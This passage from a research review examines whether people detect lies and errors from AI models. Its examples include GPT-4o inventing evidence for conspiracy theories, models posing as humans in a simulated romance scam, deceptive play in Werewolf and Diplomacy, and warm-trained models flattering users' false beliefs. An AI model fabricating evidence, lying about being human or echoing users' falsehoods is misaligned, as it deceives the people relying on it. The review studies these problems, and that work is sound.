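After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. One participant's belief that governments control behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points on average, leaving it about 6 points below where it had started. People may therefore care about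 dishonesty once they know about it. But participants learned of the deception and heard the rebuttal together, so we can't tell which changed their minds.

### When the evidence has to be accurate

The third experiment did produce a truth advantage. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which cut its success at promoting theories by about two-thirds but hardly affected its debunking. Part of the reason is that in 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not try to, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64 percent as much as it did without the accuracy instruction.

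This advantage seems to arise because a true account usually has more real evidence behind it than a false theory does, not because readers are vigilant. A model that is allowed to invent evidence can make up the difference. The outcome also depends heavily on the model. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence but tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and mostly argued against it. Participants it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

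Accurate claims can still deceive people, though. In the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate on average, promotion raised belief by 11.5 points. With the accuracy instruction, the increase was about 5 points. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined whether more persuasive models are also less accurate. In three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Most such positions are neither true nor false, so the researchers checked the 466,769 factual claims that the models made and rated 81 percent of them as accurate.

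The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which increased persuasion by 27 percent compared with simply telling models to be persuasive. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it also reduced the share of accurate claims to 62 percent, from 78 percent with other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

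The less accurate models also tended to make more claims, which may have more than made up for any influence they lost because readers sensed and resisted inaccuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making many claims, not a cause of persuasion. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more or less persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

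### Whether people respond to good arguments

Some researchers, prominently the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, think that people are much less gullible than others assume. Costello and colleagues cite him when they explain why one might expect a truth advantage. If strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and true claims usually have stronger evidence, then true claims should persuade more. Readers would only need to judge the argument for this to happen, without sensing any dishonesty.

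Danry and colleagues' results on logic offer some support. They called an explanation valid if the verdict followed logically from the reason given. Suppose a false headline reports that a governor vetoed a bill. "This is true because every bill that reached the governor was vetoed, including this one" is valid, even though its premise is false. "This is true because the governor disliked the bill" is invalid, because governors sometimes sign bills they dislike. People rated a false headline 0.35 points lower when the wrong explanation supporting it was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

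Readers can therefore notice some bad reasoning, as they sometimes noticed contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But this would not have helped them identify the deceptive explanations here, because the researchers had selected roughly equal numbers of logically valid and invalid explanations among both the honest and the deceptive ones. In lens-model terms, logical validity was a cue to an argument's strength but was almost useless as a cue to honesty.

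Other findings fit Mercier's view. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage when a model argued for its answer but not when it gave only a hint. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7 percent that far. Participants started at 55 on average, so slightly more of them had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. Promotion more often produced small changes, which suggests that it persuaded many people only that a theory might have some merit.

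Liu and colleagues found signs that people became better at resisting false arguments with practice. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the tenth. Its success rate when arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. If quiz takers had grown more suspicious of everything Claude wrote, both rates should have fallen by similar amounts, since ignoring Claude completely would have lowered their agreement with it from 89 to 70 percent when it was right and from 46 to 30 percent when it was wrong.

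Some quiz takers remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer after Claude argued against it. Overall agreement with Claude was 73 percent before they resisted an argument in this way and 61 percent afterward. Agreement with human persuaders hardly changed after people resisted them, which suggests that the drop with Claude did not occur simply because people who resist one argument are harder to persuade in general. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, resisting a false claim did not make people warier, perhaps because they had no money at stake.

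The asymmetry was much larger in what people were willing to share. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favor rose by about 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Promotion by Gemini had no clear effect.

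The gap between debunking and promotion was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Some participants may also have had doubts that their belief ratings did not capture. But people can hesitate to repeat a controversial claim in public even if they noticed nothing wrong with the argument for it.

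### Asking whether the speaker lied

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author as the political experiments, participants discussed British policy by text with either models or human persuaders, including champion debaters. Afterward, they rated how far they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). If both measures followed bell curves, the less accurate of two randomly chosen speakers would seem more dishonest about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

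Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion, and with a feeling of having learned a lot, as accurate ones were. The feeling of having learned is better evidence of whether people notice falsehoods than persuasion alone, because it does not depend on how they react once they suspect a lie. Still, the models were instructed to persuade by providing information rather than to lie, so many of the inaccurate claims that participants may have missed were probably honest errors.

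Participants also had little time to consider each claim. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the models made an average of 37 checkable claims in each, or more than two a minute. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Costello and colleagues similarly argue that people cannot check facts during a conversation, so a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade them.

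## Games and conversations in which the model hides its role

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not tell whether the false claims their participants missed were lies or mistakes. Games make the speaker's aim clearer. In Werewolf, for example, some players have a secret hostile role and a reason to mislead the others. Researchers know who has that role, so they can score guesses about it. They can also collect hours of talk in which deceiving people does no harm.

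Correct guesses about roles, however, measure something broader than lie detection. Someone can find the werewolf without recognizing a single lie, perhaps by noticing how people voted. Identifying the werewolf also does little to show which of their statements are lies. A werewolf who points out that another player has changed their vote may be telling the truth, and a villager who accuses an innocent neighbor is making an honest mistake.

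### Suspicion in Diplomacy

In a 2020 study by Peskov and colleagues, people playing the board game Diplomacy marked each message they sent as true or a lie, and each message they received as one they believed or one they suspected. The instructions described lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, which is close to the definition used in this report. With both labels, researchers can check whether the recipient noticed each lie that the sender admitted to.

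*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in 24 games between people and Meta's program Cicero. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. The people came from Diplomacy forums and knew they would face a bot, but had to guess which countries it controlled.

| Messages | Number | Readers suspected a lie | Program found a broken promise |
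|---|---|---|---|
| From Cicero to people | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| From people to people | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, though it seems to have broken its promises about half as often as they did. The last column comes from a program that extracted the moves promised in each message and compared them with the player's actual moves. This evidence is rough, because only about half of the broken promises the program reported in a test sample were real. Some of the real ones may also have been honest when made, since Cicero writes its messages to fit the moves it is planning, and any player's plans can change later.

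Cicero did not label its lies, so we can't tell how many of the 1,005 suspicions about its messages were correct. People labeled 45 of their messages to each other as lies, about 2 percent of the total. Readers suspected 162 of these messages, including five of the 45 labeled lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three, and there were too few lies to show whether readers did better than chance.

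*Should I Trust You?* (2025), also about Diplomacy, states that skilled players can recognize offers that sound too good to be true, while typical players struggle to. This skill depends on understanding what the offer would mean on the board and may have little to do with the message's wording.

Players may have distrusted Cicero because they had worked out that it was a bot. They also lied to it more often, in about 5 percent of the messages they sent it. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people could reliably identify Cicero, with an F-score of 0.81 by the end of a game. This score combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of bots found. But about two-thirds of each player's opponents were copies of Cicero, so by the usual formula, someone who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The score was 0.58 after the first turn, and the increase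 may mean that players learned to recognize Cicero, or only that they learned how many bots there were.

Cicero persuaded people to make moves they had not planned in 11 percent of its attempts, compared with 21 percent for human players. Suspicion may have limited its influence, but weaker arguments could also explain the difference. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, mainly through better strategy.

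### Models as players and judges

In many later experiments, models play every role, including the players trying to catch the one hiding its role. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), models play a murder mystery in which everyone searches a house for the key to escape while one player, the killer, tries to murder the rest. After each murder, the survivors take turns making statements, then vote on whom to banish. The game records every move, so if a killer claims to have been in the bathroom during a murder it committed in the hallway, researchers can see that the statement is false. The model also received a history of its own moves, so the false statement is probably a lie rather than an error.

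Discussion helped the innocent players overall. When GPT-3.5 played every role, they banished the killer in 43 percent of games with discussion and 32 percent without it. With an older model, GPT-3 Curie, the figures were 55 and 33 percent. But only players who had not seen the murder benefited, and they could simply have believed a witness.

Eyewitnesses provide a better test because they already knew who the killer was. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82 percent of the time without discussion but only 70 percent with it, so some seem to have trusted the killer's denials over what they had seen. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted for the killer.

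O'Gara also found that more advanced models were usually more successful killers. The other players banished them in 36 percent of games on average, compared with 51 percent for less advanced models. He attributes this to better deception in the discussions, since both groups were about equally likely to kill in front of a witness. But GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures. All of these models are now very old. The study also had no human players, so it doesn't show whether a person would have believed the killers.

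Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tried to compare models with people as deceivers in Mafia, which is essentially the same game as Werewolf. GPT-4o played 35 games against itself, with two mafia members among ten players, and the researchers compared these with 28 human games from an earlier study. For both sets, another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript up to a certain day and named two suspects. Because the judge was a model, the study doesn't measure how well people detect deception by a model.

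With ten players, someone who named two at random would include at least one mafia member this often:

1 − (8/10 × 7/9) = 0.38

GPT-4 Turbo did so for 52 percent of the transcripts from the models' games and 59 percent of those from the human games. It named both members correctly for 8 percent of the model transcripts and 13 percent of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive more effectively than people in this setting.

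The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, but many of these are longer or shorter versions of the same game. Even if each transcript were a separate game, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. By the fourth day GPT-4 Turbo did better on the models' games (78 versus 62.5 percent), although only 17 games lasted that long.

The transcripts also differed in ways unrelated to deception. Messages averaged 110 words in the models' games and 6 in the human ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly 70 times as much text to read per game. Kao and colleagues define everything a mafia member says as a lie, although much of it can be true.

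In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Despite the title, they stress that they did not check whether any of the statements were true. They also wanted to avoid mistaking a player's job for deceit. The seer, for example, learns other players' identities and reports them, so it talks differently from an ordinary villager even though both are on the same side. A simple program could tell the good side's special roles from villagers with about 90 percent accuracy. Cui and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, although wolves still have the advantage of knowing who their teammates are.

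The wolves used more words expressing certainty than the villagers did, more expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. The clearest difference was in words that intensify emotion. A randomly chosen wolf statement would score higher on these than a randomly chosen villager statement about 57 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But nearly all of this difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), which one wolf used to call two matching reports too much of a coincidence. The difference is therefore a fragile sign that a speaker is a wolf, and an even less reliable sign that a statement is a lie.

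Three people then rated 392 of the statements without knowing the speakers' roles. They gave wolves higher ratings for emotional emphasis, explaining too much in their own defense, presenting themselves as trustworthy and focusing on themselves. The largest difference, for overexplaining, was 0.42 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The raters could therefore perceive some differences between wolves and villagers, but Cui and colleagues did not ask them to guess who was a wolf. Perceiving these differences would not necessarily help, because a reader who took displays of trustworthiness at face value would have trusted the wolves more.

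Five models tried to identify the wolves. Each saw two labeled statements from each role, taken from other games, and then judged 480 single statements, half of them from wolves. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8 to 70.2 percent. That is higher than the 54 percent that people average when judging whether other people are lying, but the tasks are very different, because the models had labeled examples and were identifying a role rather than judging whether a statement was a lie.

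### People questioning models

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which visitors to an Italian science festival acted as judges. Each player questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime, such as the theft of bank passwords. The innocent copy was instructed to answer truthfully, while the guilty copy could lie or tell the truth. Players could ask each copy up to four questions before deciding which to shut down.

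Players identified the guilty copy in 56.6 percent of 415 completed sessions, which is only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing but more than chance would readily explain. Because they chose between one honest speaker and one deceptive one, a general tendency to believe could not affect the result, and the percentage estimates the AUC. That estimate, 0.57, equals the figure that Bond and DePaulo's averages imply for people judging one another. The match may be partly a coincidence, since players could question the models while most judges in the older studies only watched or listened. An artificial voice could also read the answers aloud, so the game did not test reading alone.

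Players who used all eight questions were right about as often as everyone else. Those who accused a model outright were right in 51 percent of sessions, compared with 60 percent for those who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation lets the guilty model give a convincing denial. Players who asked about specific facts of the case, such as the times of events, were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the others. Both differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either tactic helped. Questions about the facts may have failed because both models knew the case equally well, unlike a suspect who does not know what evidence the interviewer holds.

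The answers nevertheless contained information that players did not use. The guilty model hedged in 30 percent of its answers and the innocent one in 17 percent, and the guilty model turned questions back on the player three times as often. A simple statistical program using such features identified the guilty model in 75.6 percent of sessions. Even choosing the model that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8 percent of the time.

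As in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment with weekend plans, the program had the advantage of learning from labeled examples. It also learned to recognize only one model in one kind of role. Both copies had instructions to persuade the player to keep them running, and other models might behave differently when playing a guilty suspect.

### When the model passes for a person

Festival visitors knew that they were talking to machines, but in other experiments people have to work out whether they are. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed a version of this test. When the model was told to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the person more often than they chose the real one.

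Judges in a Turing test try to tell whether a human or a model wrote a text. They are not asked to detect lies, but a model can seldom pass without deceiving them. If a model says it is a student but gives a contrary answer when asked neutrally, its claim to be a student is a lie by the definition used here. A judge who picks the model as the human has probably believed at least one such lie, but this does not show how well the judge would recognize lies about anything else.

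Judges can do better if they ask about things the model has no way of knowing. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), small groups of middle school students chatted anonymously with one another and with GPT-4o mini bots that impersonated them. After each round the students voted on whom to remove. On the first day 79.3 percent of their votes correctly identified a bot, and on the second 86.7 percent did, even though the bots had more personal details to imitate by then. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10), though a further analysis that allowed for differences between players found evidence of an improvement.

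These scores make the task look easier than it was. Half of the participants in each chat were bots at the start, and each student could easily recognize the one impersonating them. The change in students' tactics is more informative. Messages exploiting information the bots lacked rose from 3 to 15 percent of all messages. One student asked what color the wall was, and also found that a bot would count six people in the chat when only three were human. Students also coordinated their votes more, so some may have voted correctly by following a classmate.

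People have no reason to try such tests unless they suspect they are talking to a machine. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage of an online scam. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, believing both were people. One was a person, and the other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The volunteers trusted the AI system more than the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. At the end of the week, 46 percent (about ten people) followed its suggestion to install a harmless app, compared with 18 percent (about four people) for the human partner. The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better.

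The trust ratings are close to what this report calls an impression of sincerity. Volunteers described the AI system as caring and a good listener while it was lying to them about being human. A few became suspicious, and at least one asked directly whether a machine was writing the messages, but nearly all decided that their partner was human. Asking directly would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues later put five such questions to three models with the same instructions to pose as a person, 20 times each, and none ever admitted to being an AI system.

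When the week was over, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI system, and 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, with people reinterpreting oddities they had previously explained away. Hindsight could explain why the signs now seemed obvious, but not by itself why nearly everyone chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. The task had also become much easier, because volunteers now knew that exactly one partner was a machine and only had to compare the two, whereas during the week they had to suspect a friendly partner without any prompting. The conversations evidently contained enough information to tell the partners apart, but the volunteers had little reason to look for it until they were told.

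## Fluency, warmth and conversational style

The volunteers who spent a week texting with a disguised AI system called it caring and a good listener. They were describing its manner, which a developer can change without intending to change the facts it states. Three features of manner are easy to confuse. *Fluency* is how smoothly a text reads, which depends on things like correct grammar and a clear order. *Assertiveness* is how firmly a text presents its claims as settled. *Warmth* is how friendly and well-meaning the speaker seems.

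Suppose someone asks which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and a model answers Venezuela when the correct answer is Colombia. "Venezuela comes second, after Brazil" is fluent. "It is Venezuela, without question" is more assertive, and "What a lovely question! It's Venezuela" is warmer. Trusting one version more than another helps a reader only if that style is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

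### Why easy reading can feel like truth

*Processing fluency* is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. It describes the reader's experience rather than the text, though fluent text is usually easy to process. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often.

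A common explanation for why easily read statements seem truer is that people mistake ease of reading for the ease that comes from familiarity or from fit with what they already know. Familiarity and fit are reasonable signs of truth if most of what a reader has heard before was true. In a 2007 experiment, Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements in which the easily read ones tended to be false. Afterward, they judged easily read statements false more often. People therefore seem to learn from experience whether ease is a sign of truth or of falsehood.

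### Whether fluency still means anything

Writing a clear, well-organized account of a technical subject takes a person effort and usually some understanding, so readers once had reason to trust fluent writing and to suspect that a clumsy account came from someone who knew less. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Fluency illustrates the problem, because a model can write equally polished prose about what it knows and what it has made up.

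In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had published in 2018. According to the summary, poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The study did not look at memory; it analyzed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. Illingworth writes that he noticed the error only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and he thinks a figure like 27 percent makes a sentence seem fact-checked.

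Fluency also varies too little to be much use. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people check 900 texts, mostly by language models, for ten kinds of error. They found grammar or spelling mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of the texts. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are false and only one of the 100 is badly written. Even if that one is false, a reader who relied on bad writing would catch only one of the 20 false answers, for an AUC of 0.525.

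The same reasoning applies to comparing models. Bad grammar might still reveal a very weak model, but even the models in that study, which are now far behind the best, made almost no writing mistakes. Fluency is therefore very little help to a reader choosing between two current models.

Processing fluency is still somewhat useful to readers, because some of it comes from the content. In the first fabrication experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers may have doubted that the Sun is neon green partly because the idea was hard to fit with what they knew. This kind of fluency depends on the reader's knowledge, so a model cannot create it just by writing well. It offers no protection to readers who know nothing about the subject, which would include most readers of a summary of Illingworth's paper.

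### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether assertive wording hides mistakes. They gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable", or in a cautious and uncertain way, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". The models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. One group of paid raters marked which kinds of error each response contained, and other groups rated its overall quality and assertiveness. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

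The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The raters thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. At least in this comparison, then, the raters were wrong to associate caution with more errors.

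The raters also missed a stylistic cue that might have helped them judge accuracy. Other instructions made models write in complex, technical language or in very simple words. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the complex responses, but the raters' estimates hardly changed.

The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard. They also left out the model's refusals to answer, which rose from 3.5 to 24 percent under the cautious instruction, so the remaining responses may not be typical. That instruction also invited the model to express doubt explicitly, which may affect readers differently from a less forceful tone alone.

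In a further test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different request. Raters marked more factual errors in these responses, although the mismatch did not make their facts any less accurate. They seem to have let their general impression of a response influence their judgment of its facts, and assertiveness might have its effect in the same way. People judging a speaker's honesty are similarly influenced by how competent the speaker seems.

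This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Responses that seemed more assertive also received higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may simply sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. But when Hosking and colleagues compared models at the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 was more assertive than the rest. Its developer had also used ratings most directly, by rewarding it during training for responses people would probably prefer. The models differed in other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence. It fits Steyvers and colleagues' conjecture about the effects of such training.

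### Whether a friendly manner makes people believe more

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how conversational style affects the credibility of false health advice. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received an answer containing misinformation, in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

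Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. People seem less inclined to apply it to a machine that chats with them. Because the heuristic is about machines in general, the conversational style may have raised trust without changing how anyone examined the claim about ginger.

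The experiment also tested four ways of letting participants verify the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. According to McVerry, nearly half of those who had the choice used the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Where clicking was optional, this difference may be partly because people who are already doubtful are probably more likely to check.

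Every answer in the experiment was false, so it cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true advice from false. The style might also have made them more likely to believe correct advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, including the one about plants in South America. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of these answers were correct and three false. Participants could search the web or consult other AI systems before choosing their own answer.

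To vary only the style, the researchers first generated neutral answers, then had a model rewrite the same content with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one style.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). The estimated odds of agreeing were about twice as high, so someone who would have accepted 40 percent of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58 percent of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance on chatbots.

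Warmth also nearly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot's correct answers, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). This estimate is so close to the one for incorrect answers that warmth may have made people more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot said, rather than worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That would explain why warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right overall. Even the general effect on agreement is uncertain, because it was not significant when the researchers analyzed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

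The comparison may also understate the effect of warmth. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a moderately friendly one.

Warmth did not noticeably change whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Warmth therefore did not seem to make careful people less likely to check, though it may have influenced what they decided afterward.

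Other studies of style have produced mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people trusted an extroverted financial advisor more even though its guidance was worse. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that they were less likely to fall for its fabrications when it was polite. A chatbot can be polite without being warm, but the result is a reason not to assume that every pleasant manner makes people more gullible.

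### Training a model to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warm answers are as accurate as less warm ones. If they were, a warm manner would do little harm. The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's text leads users to infer good intentions, including trustworthiness, which is close to an impression of sincerity.

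The researchers took 3,667 responses from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then trained five models to write like the rewritten responses and compared each model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also asked the questions again, adding things such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a mistaken guess at the answer.

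| What the user added to the question | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase for questions with nothing added was 7.4 points. That is still substantial, because the original models answered 4 to 35 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models describe the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

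Retraining a model can damage it in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. All the warm models except the smallest also scored about the same as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm models' errors were therefore not due to a general loss of ability. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

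One possible reason is that models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. A model that learns to sound like a supportive friend may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's, might keep the warmth without the errors.

These results would make warmth a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Suppose an original model gets 15 percent of questions wrong, its warm version gets 22.4 percent wrong, and a reader sees equal numbers of answers from both. Warm answers then make up 60 percent of the wrong answers and 48 percent of the right ones. A reader who always trusted the warmer answer would have an AUC of 0.44, and one who always distrusted it would have an AUC of only 0.56, which is about as well as people do at judging one another's lies.

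That calculation applies to two versions of the same model. A reader comparing products from different companies cannot conclude that the friendlier one is less accurate, because the products differ in many other ways. The five models are also old, and developers may since have found ways to train for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people believed the warm models' mistakes, so the claim that warmth misleads readers also depends on the mixed findings on trust.

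### Flattery and the appearance of honesty

The third and fourth rows of additions in the table involve *sycophancy*, models' tendency to echo a user's opinions even when those opinions are wrong. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. If a model answers correctly when asked neutrally but agrees with a user who states a wrong answer, its agreement is close to a lie, unless the user's opinion has changed what the model represents as true.

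Users may nevertheless regard a flattering model as more trustworthy. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who received advice from models about personal conflicts rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust rose more after a model promoted a conspiracy theory than after it debunked one, and flattery may help explain the difference. Trust is not quite the same as perceived honesty, since people can also trust an advisor because they think it is competent.

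Flattery is particularly hard to detect because readers mostly recognize false statements by comparing them with what they already believe. A sycophantic model's false statements agree with the reader's mistaken beliefs, so the comparison makes them seem true.

Asking a question without revealing an opinion makes a model less likely to flatter the user, but the warm models made more mistakes than the originals even when the user had added nothing to the question.

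## Hedges and expressions of confidence

A *hedge* is a phrase that weakens a claim or marks doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", while a phrase like "without question" strengthens a claim. How likely the model considers a claim to be true, how firmly it states the claim and how sure the reader becomes can all differ, so a reader who takes such phrases at face value may misjudge the model's confidence.

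A model asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil might wrongly answer "It is Venezuela, without question" while assigning Venezuela a 40 percent probability. The wording is about as firm as English allows. A reader who knows nothing about plants might end up 90 percent sure of the answer, while a Colombian botanist would give it almost no chance. If the model instead wrote "I'm not sure, but I think it's Venezuela", its own estimate would still be 40 percent, though the first reader's confidence might fall to 50 percent.

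### What "I'm not sure" does to readers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine and adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two others, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

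| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Reader's answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better.

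People were less keen to use the system again after first-person hedges (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than after impersonal ones (3.36). They were also more likely to attribute the system's uncertainty to its own limitations after first-person hedges (21 versus 7 percent). But neither kind of hedge noticeably changed ratings of the system's trustworthiness (its competence, good intentions and integrity), so readers can evidently rely on a system less without finding it less sincere.

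Randomly placed hedges probably raised accuracy because they made readers depend less on the system. It was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74 percent of the time, so almost anything that reduced readers' dependence on it would have helped. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised readers' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the system was right. These figures imply a d′ of about 1.3 with or without a hedge, so the hedge made readers more skeptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

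The same figures suggest when random hedging would stop being useful. If the system is right with probability p, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

change = 8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

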